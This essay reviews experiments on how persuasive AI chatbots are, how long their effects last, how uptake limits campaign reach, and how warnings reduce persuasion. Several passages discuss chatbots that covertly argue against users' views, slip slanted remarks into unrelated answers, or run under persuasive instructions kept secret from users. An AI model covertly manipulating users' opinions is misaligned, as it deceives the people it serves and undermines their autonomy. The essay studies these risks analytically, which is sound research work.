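Reinforcement means that repetition makes an earlier effect last longer. A person who hears an argument again may find it more familiar and easier to recall. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that many studies have found that repetition powerfully affects audiences, and cites research by Fazio, Pillai and Patel on repeated claims in everyday settings. This research is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot can make a new argument in every conversation.

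According to the same publication, many social factors besides the media contribute when attitudes change. Friends, family and rival campaigns may counter a chatbot's arguments between conversations. They may also respond more strongly once someone starts to express the new opinion, in which case less of the effect would survive later than at first. Participants in a single-session experiment answer the final questions before they have time to meet any of this opposition.

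*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of long conversations between people and language models, found that participants changed their stance less often as the conversation went on, and rarely after about the twentieth turn. Participants may have habituated to the model's style, meaning that they responded to it less as they got used to it. The model may also have run out of new arguments, or the participants who were open to persuasion may have changed their minds early. A month's break could restore some of the effect if people had just grown tired of the conversation, but would do little if the model had no new arguments.

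Trust in a model can grow with experience. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people talked to an AI three times over a month, at the start, after two weeks and after four. Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0 to 28.5 percent, signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7 percent, and participants questioned the AI less. Over the five days of *Tailored to you*, participants also became more willing to take a model's advice. Both results suggest that a later exposure could be more persuasive than the first, but neither shows that people became easier to persuade on a particular issue.

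Experience can also make people suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion might be self-limiting if people learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-generated. They consider the evidence for this weak so far, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect. But a label only identifies the source, whereas people in the quiz experiment could learn whether their partner was reliable.

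### Ten questions with the same persuader

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) is another version of the quiz paper by Liu and colleagues. It examines whether persuasion changed over the ten questions. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 points more often than a human persuader's. This lead shrank by about 1 point per question, leaving about 4 points by the tenth. Human persuaders remained equally successful throughout. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of them and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

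The decline depended on whether the persuader argued for the right answer.

| Persuader | Change per question when arguing for the wrong answer | Change per question when arguing for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −1.58 points | −0.45 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek v3 | −1.29 points | −0.43 points (not significant) |
| Human persuaders | −0.03 points (not significant) | +0.24 points (not significant) |

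Claude's influence declined more than three times as steeply for wrong answers as for right ones. This pattern fits suspicion better than inattention, which should have reduced Claude's influence for both. Its overall effect on accuracy was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones, so it had about as much influence to lose on either. The decline for right answers is imprecisely estimated, though, so the true difference may be smaller.

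A further analysis supports this. The team looked at questions where Claude had argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80 percent confident in the right one. These people had presumably noticed that their partner was misleading them. Their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 percent before such a question to 60.5 percent afterwards. Compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0 to 57.4 percent, but compliance with human persuaders hardly changed. People who resist one false argument may know more and resist others too, though that should have affected the results for human persuaders as well.

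Habituation may still have contributed. When the team asked a newer Claude model to count repetitive turns of phrase, it counted an average of 5.3 in Claude's conversations, 5.7 in DeepSeek's and 3.1 in human persuaders'. Quiz takers may have learned to recognise the models' style and take it as a sign that someone was trying to persuade them.

The quiz is a poor model of repeated persuasion on one issue. Each question was about something new, the session took about half an hour, and the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time. Few people would keep consulting an adviser who misled them that often. But a chatbot that is usually helpful and argues for a doubtful claim once a month might lose little trust, especially if the claim is about policy and the user has no correct answer to check it against.

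### Four weeks with the same model

In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults completed four weekly ten-turn conversations with a language model in spring 2025. The team randomly assigned each person a topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) and a model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large), and kept both the same for all four conversations.

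In *Talk2AI*, hidden instructions told the models to point out fallacies in the person's first message, keep their replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject, but did not give the models a position to argue for. Participants saw prompts that encouraged them to ask for details, offer counterarguments and question the model's certainty. The study therefore recorded repeated argument, but not repeated attempts to move people towards a chosen view.

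After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity related to the topic. The paper describes the dataset but does not report how these answers changed from week to week.

Even a clear trend would be hard to interpret, because everyone talked to a model. If people's conviction fell over the four weeks, the conversations could have weakened it, but so could news about the topic or having to defend the same arguments every week.

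Participants also did not rate their opinion before each conversation, so the only measure of change is their own estimate. Someone who answers 40 every week to the question about opinion change may have changed their mind a little more each time, or may have changed it once and reported the same change four times. The two cases would be very different paths in the worked example.

The people who finished may also have been unusual. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks, so the dataset contains 29 percent of those who registered. If people who disliked arguing with a chatbot left early, the results could understate how common habituation and suspicion are.

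Because Carrillo and colleagues assigned models and topics at random, researchers can still use the data to compare models or topics with one another. For example, they could test whether reported opinion change falls faster with one model than another, provided that similar people dropped out of each group. Participants also rated their trust in language models before every conversation, so researchers can check whether people whose trust grew went on to report more change. Any such link would be only a correlation, because being persuaded by a model may also increase people's trust in it.

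### How to measure what a second exposure adds

Researchers would have to vary the number of exposures at random to distinguish the paths in the worked example. Neither *Talk2AI* nor *Tailored to you* did this. In the expert-persuader study, some people discussed the same issue in more than one experiment, but they chose to come back, so they may differ from those who did not.

A suitable experiment would follow four groups for two months. One group would have a persuasive conversation in both months, one only in the first month, one only in the second and one in neither. Everyone would rate the issue at the end of the second month.

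| Group | If both conversations are equally strong | If the second is half as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither month | 0 pp | 0 pp |
| First month only | 4 pp | 4 pp |
| Second month only | 10 pp | 10 pp |
| Both months | 14 pp | 9 pp |

If the two conversations are equally strong, the second adds 14 − 4 = 10 points, the same as a first conversation held at that time. If the second is half as strong, it adds 9 − 4 = 5 points. The group with only the second conversation is needed to tell whether a weaker result in the second month is due to the earlier conversation or to a change in the news.

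If opinions have a standard deviation of 14 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions, about 250 people per group would be enough to detect a loss of half the effect. Detecting a loss of a fifth would take about 1,540 per group, or 6,150 in total, all of whom would have to stay until the end. To end up with that many, the researchers would need to recruit about 9,000 people if the dropout rate matched that of the expert-persuader follow-up, or about 21,000 if it matched that of *Talk2AI*. The study would need a third month to show whether repetition also changes how much of the effect survives, because until then the results would be the same whether repetition led to reinforcement, counterarguments or no change.

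## From assigned conversations to ordinary use

The effect of an assigned conversation is a poor estimate of the same model's effect in ordinary use, because few people choose to talk to a model that is trying to change their political views. In Kalla's field experiment, where the subject had to come up on its own, eight weeks of covert argument had about a tenth of the effect of one assigned conversation. Experiments overstate the risk more for a campaign, which has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, than for a company whose chatbot is already popular.

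### An older conflict between experiments and surveys

In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland addressed a similar discrepancy in *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change*. Experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience, but a survey study of the 1940 US presidential election concluded that the campaign had changed the positions of only about 5 percent of respondents.

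Hovland argued that both findings could be right. An experiment exposes everyone to the message, whereas outside the laboratory people mostly listen to the side they already favour. Experimenters also measured opinions soon after the message and tended to pick issues on which opinions were fairly easy to change. Survey researchers studied issues that mattered more to people, over months in which people could discuss them with friends.

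Most of this applies to AI experiments too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, chose their 60 policies from those on which chatbots had already proved persuasive in the study of 707 positions. That made sense, because they could test whether disclosure weakens persuasion only if the chatbot was persuasive without it. But it means their chatbot's 12.6-point effect without disclosure is probably larger than it would be for a typical policy.

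Effects can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the setting. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared academic trials of nudges, such as reminders and simpler letters, with 126 trials run by two US "nudge units" on a total of 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. Much of the gap came from selective publication, since journals tend to publish small trials when the results are large. This probably matters less for AI persuasion, where the main experiments have thousands of participants and would have been worth publishing whatever they found.

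Experiments may still be a good guide to which of two treatments works better. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green (2015) reanalysed political experiments run in both the laboratory and the field, and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of effects.

### The argument in premises

The case against reading study effects as real-world effects has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's persuasive effect depends on the conditions under which people meet it.
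2. Experiments fix those conditions at values that are unusual in ordinary use.
3. The errors this causes do not cancel out.
4. So the effect in an experiment does not show how large the effect in ordinary use would be.

The experiments on format and subject matter support the first premise. The second follows almost directly from how the studies are designed, as the table comparing typical conditions shows. The table's last column gives a judgement about the direction of each error.

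| Condition | Typical experiment | Ordinary use | Experiment's estimate is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the conversation starts | The researcher assigns it and pays for it | People choose what to discuss | Too high |
| The model's aim | To change one opinion | Usually to help with something else | Too high |
| Other influences | Almost none before the final question | Friends, news, rival campaigns, warnings about AI | Too high |
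| Delay before measurement | Minutes | Days to months | Too high |
| Number of conversations | One | Many | Too low if trust grows, too high if suspicion grows |
| What the model knows about the person | Nothing, or a short profile | Possibly months of conversations | Too low if a long record helps |

The third premise is harder to defend because the errors go in both directions. The conclusion also doesn't imply that experiments overstate AI's influence. They overstate it only if the upward errors are larger than the downward ones, which can only be determined from data.

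### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Kalla ran the most direct test so far, a preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

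Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbot persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

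The covert effect is small, but it may not be zero. If the three groups were equal in size and people's earlier ratings correlated with their later ones at 0.8, the margin of error would be about 0.05 standard deviations. The true effect could then be between zero and about 0.08 standard deviations, which is almost a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

The result's implications for other subjects depend on how often the policy came up. If it came up with only some users, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who discussed it would be 0.034 divided by their share of all users.

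| Share of users who discussed the policy | Average effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 20% | 0.17 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

The 0.034 result could mean that covert argument hardly works, if everyone discussed the policy, or that it worked about as well as the open conversation, if only one user in ten did. In the second case, a chatbot that covertly argued about something people often ask about, such as diet or which phone to buy, might have a large effect.

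Chat records could distinguish these cases. Users who bring up the policy do so before the covert chatbot has argued about it, so they should be similar to users who bring it up with the unmodified chatbot. Comparing the two groups would give the effect on people who were exposed to the covert arguments. The records would also show how much the chatbot argued each time, which matters because a sentence or two of slanted advice is a much weaker attempt at persuasion than several minutes of open debate.

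Timing also favoured the open conversation, which came after the eight weeks of ordinary use. The effect of a covert argument in the second week had about six weeks to fade before the end. In the follow-ups of single conversations, more than half of the effect faded in the first month. If about half of the covert effect had faded on average, the original effect would have been about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

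The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 therefore reflects openness, amount of argument and timing as well as repetition. Two more groups would help to separate these factors. One would have the open conversation in the first week and answer the final questions in the eighth, to show how much of the gap is due to the effect fading. The other would have a single covert conversation at the end, with the chatbot steering the user to the policy, to show how much is due to openness.

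The comparison with an unmodified chatbot also leaves out any influence the unmodified chatbot itself had. *The AI's Poker Face* suggests there may be some. In that 2026 experiment, 616 people rated an issue from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"), and some then discussed it with a voice chatbot. Compared with a control group, a chatbot that argued for "not far enough" moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, and one that argued for "too far" moved them 0.38 points the other way. A chatbot with no side to argue moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", or nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. If Kalla's unmodified chatbot also had a slant, it would have affected all three groups, so comparing them would not reveal it.

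Kalla's covert chatbot also waited for the subject to come up, but a real persuader wouldn't have to. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the persuasion researcher Jacob Teeny gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot about dinner and is told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A chatbot could make such remarks every day. Each would probably have a tiny effect, and users might notice the pattern, but Kalla's experiment can't rule out that the effects add up.

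### From one person to a population

A campaign cares about its effect on a whole electorate, which includes all the people who never talk to its chatbot:

population effect = reach × uptake × effect × retention

Reach is the share of the population invited to talk, and uptake is the share of those invited who accept. The effect is the average immediate effect on the people who have the conversation, and retention is how much of that effect remains at the moment that matters, such as election day.

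Suppose a campaign texts 40 percent of voters and 5 percent of them have a conversation with its chatbot. The campaign has then reached 2 percent of the electorate. If the conversation moves these people 10 percentage points and 14 percent of the effect remains on election day, as in the ten-month follow-up of the expert-persuader study, the population effect is:

0.40 × 0.05 × 10 × 0.14 = 0.028 pp

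In an electorate of 10 million, that is 2,800 people. A campaign that held all its conversations the day before the election would lose little to fading, but even then the effect would be only about 0.2 points, or 20,000 people. (This treats a change in opinion as a change in votes, which is generous, since opinions and actions don't always move together.)

For campaign outreach, this arithmetic settles the third premise. If only 2 percent of voters have the conversation, the effect on each of them would have to be 50 times larger to produce the same average effect as if every voter had it. A 10-point effect would have to grow to 500 points on a 100-point scale, and trust, memory and repetition can't add that much.

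Multiplying four averages also assumes that the people who accept an invitation are as persuadable as everyone else. Suppose a conversation moves supporters 4 points and opponents 16, and each group is half the electorate. The average effect is then 10 points. But if 3 percent of supporters have the conversation and only 1 percent of opponents do, the average effect among those who take part is (3 × 4 + 1 × 16) ÷ 4 = 7 points, and the population effect falls from 0.028 to about 0.020. A campaign that attracted more opponents than supporters would do better than the formula predicts.

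### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues measured uptake as well as persuasion. They borrowed the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it, and argued that research on AI had focused almost entirely on acceptance.

Their first experiment tested acceptance among 5,198 Americans, 3,412 of whom answered again five weeks later. Averaged across three immigration questions, a little over half of the immediate effect remained for both the chatbot (0.206 points on a five-point scale) and the teacher's video (0.196 points). On the question of whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points later.

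To test reception, the team bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, first with no reward and then with an offer of $1. They compared the results with paying survey participants on Prolific. They then divided the cost of each conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded person | Possible scale |
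|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement and $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 people persuaded if 130 million saw it |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 people persuaded |
| Human video as a YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 people persuaded in a month |

Very few people who saw the Meta advertisement started a conversation. Of the 8,253 who saw the version with the reward, 73, or 0.9 percent, wrote at least two messages. If all 130 million people in the team's projection saw it, the population effect would be 0.009 × 5 percentage points, or about 0.04 percentage points. The true effect could well be lower, because people are more likely to respond to a university than to a campaign.

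These figures illustrate the title of a paper that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness*. Among people in the experiment, the chatbot's effect was only 4 percent larger than the video's. But everyone in the experiment was exposed, while fewer than one in a hundred of the people who saw the advertisement were. Raising uptake from 1 to 5 percent would help a campaign more than doubling its chatbot's persuasiveness.

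Newer models are more persuasive than the two Claude models in these experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Greater persuasiveness increases the effect in the formula, but not reach or uptake.

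The apparent cost advantage of chatbots also depends on assumptions that favour them. The team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The team used the lowest answer for the video but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

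Let *d* be the share of the video's effect that survives outside the experiment. Each view costs $0.05 and persuades 0.05 × *d* people, so:

cost per persuaded person = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × *d*) = $1 ÷ *d*

When *d* is 1 percent, this gives the team's figure of $100. At about 2 percent, the video costs no more than the cheapest chatbot conversations, and at the experts' median of 14 percent it costs $7. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its effect, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. People who choose to chat are probably paying more attention than people waiting for an advertisement to end, so the chatbot's effect may need a smaller discount. But it still needs some discount, because the team found that people who came from Meta engaged less than those from Prolific.

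Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions. With them, the estimate shows how cheap chatbots could be if nearly everything went well, but it is less useful for forecasting what a campaign would pay. "Persuaded" here also means supporting lower fees for undocumented students, and winning a vote for a candidate may be much harder.

### Warnings about the model

In ordinary use, people may already have heard that a chatbot is biased or manipulative. Hedrih (2026) notes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that participants may see an AI as more neutral in a scientific study than they would elsewhere.

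DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of casting doubt on that neutrality. The 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it for three rounds with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' position. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. A stronger version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

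| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | — |
| Milder warning of bias | 0.93 | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| Stronger warning of bias | 0.86 | 28% (16 to 40%) |

Without a warning, 34.4 percent of people fully reversed their view, compared with 22.1 percent after the stronger warning. The 28 percent reduction may be too low. The study had no group that skipped the conversation, and it selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement, some of whom would have given a lower rating the second time even without the conversation. If this accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, and for the same amount in the warned group, the conversation's own effect fell from 0.90 to 0.56, a reduction of 38 percent.

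The stronger warning made people write and argue more, but it did not make them more dismissive. This fits Tomaino's finding that people see little point in arguing with a machine. Telling them that the machine favours the other side may give them a reason to argue.

A warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning any party. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced attitude change by 48 percent (37 to 59 percent). It did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

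The first experiment concerned housing policy and the second covered 15 political questions. In the second, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning. The reductions in persuasion were modest, at 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment and 3.2 points for the general warning in the second.

Both teams showed their warning just before the conversation, so the objection to the persuasion findings also applies to the findings on warnings. Someone who took a short course on AI in January may not think of it when a chatbot mentions housing policy in June, and someone who sees the same label every day may stop reading it. If the protection fades as quickly as persuasion does, these studies overstate how well warnings would work in ordinary use. The effect of political attacks on AI companies might last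 longer, because politicians and the media can repeat them for months.

### Dislike of AI outreach

People may also refuse to talk to a campaign's chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to contact them about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether the contact came from a person or a chatbot and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade.

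Participants in both countries rated contact from a chatbot as less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions than contact from a person. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. Their reactions were negative in similar ways when the contact tried to persuade rather than inform them, whether it came from a chatbot or a person.

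Replacing a person with a chatbot clearly lowered five of the six outcomes in both countries, the exception being willingness to take part. So although people dislike AI outreach, the experiment does not show that this dislike would reduce uptake. Respondents were also judging an imagined conversation, and agreeing to one in a survey is much easier than replying to an unexpected text.

Damage to the organisation's reputation could matter more than low uptake, since it may affect people who never use the chatbot. In the earlier example, a campaign gained 0.2 points immediately by talking to 2 percent of voters. If news of the chatbot reached half of the electorate and lowered support among them by half a point, the campaign would lose 0.25 points overall, more than it gained. These figures are invented, but an experiment that measures only the chatbot's users would miss any such loss.

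### Where the real-world effects are

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that models are persuasive in experiments but calls this the easy part. Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a 2026 preprint, similarly predicts that AI will reinforce existing habits, with most people continuing to follow little political news.

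Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in politics and found hardly any:

- US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost heavily.
- Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, although a late swing due to AI advertising should have helped Republicans.
- Only 1.7 percent of the voters whom one campaign targeted with AI text messages replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.
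- OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models covered five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

The text messages are the most relevant of these because they led to real conversations. Their uptake of 1.7 percent is close to the 2 percent in the worked example and about twice what Chen and colleagues found on Meta. This supports the view that uptake is the main obstacle, but it doesn't measure how much the chatbot persuaded the people who replied.

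The election results are much weaker evidence. An advertisement made with AI is still a static message, so we can learn little about conversations from the spending, and parties may spend most where they expect to struggle. The expected effect is also too small to see in the polls. Detecting a population effect of 0.028 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome would take about 50 million people with the campaign and 50 million without it. A polling error of four points can hide an effect a hundred times larger. The midterms are evidence against claims that AI can swing a national election by several points, but we can't tell from them whether it had a small effect or none.

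Human campaigns have had few visible effects on election results either. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact in US general elections and concluded that the best estimate of its average effect on whom people vote for was zero. It may be hard to persuade voters in a general election by any means, so the lack of visible effects from AI is not good evidence that it is less persuasive than people.

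Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not yet outperform professionals in the real world, but stresses how little anyone knows about AI's persuasive abilities, which researchers understand much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch's definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships. Experiments do both for the model by recruiting and paying participants. A model could be excellent at one-to-one argument and poor at the other skills, or the reverse.

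Campaigns' use of conversational AI is also recent. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns tried AI text conversations in the 2026 midterms, to persuade voters or to find out what they cared about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI". These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so even a low response rate can produce many.

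Campaigns may also be able to influence the chatbots that voters already use, which would avoid the problem of uptake. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that supports new candidates, has built a system to help those candidates shape what chatbots say about them to voters. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, says candidates have much more control over this than they realise. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate has chosen the subject and wants an answer, but no experiment described here measures how much such answers change votes.

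A company that controls a popular chatbot has an even larger advantage in reach. Kalla's estimate of 1 percentage point already accounts for how often users raised the policy and how much of the effect faded. If half of a country's adults used a covertly persuasive chatbot, the population effect would be 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, or 50,000 people in an electorate of 10 million. That is about 18 times the effect in the campaign example. The estimate is imprecise and concerns a single economic policy, and a company would have to keep the instructions secret from millions of users. Still, half a point could decide a close election, so covert persuasion could do harm even if its effect on each user is small.

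Experiments could also underestimate how persuasive chatbots are over longer periods. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust and feel attached to them, and most experiments end before either can happen. Kalla's participants had eight weeks to develop some trust, yet the covert effect stayed small. This is evidence that influence does not build up quickly, though weaker evidence if the policy seldom came up. People who have confided in the same assistant for two years may also respond differently from people given a new chatbot for a study.

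A campaign that already texts voters could measure its chatbot's effect fairly cheaply by waiting for voters to reply and then randomly assigning them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect on a yes-or-no question. At an uptake of 1.7 percent, that would take roughly 47,000 texts if everyone who replied also answered the final question. The response rate would show the uptake, and comparing the two groups would show the effect on people who had chosen to talk. If the campaign instead randomised who received a text, it would need about 1.4 million voters per group to detect the same effect, because 98 percent of those texted would never reply.
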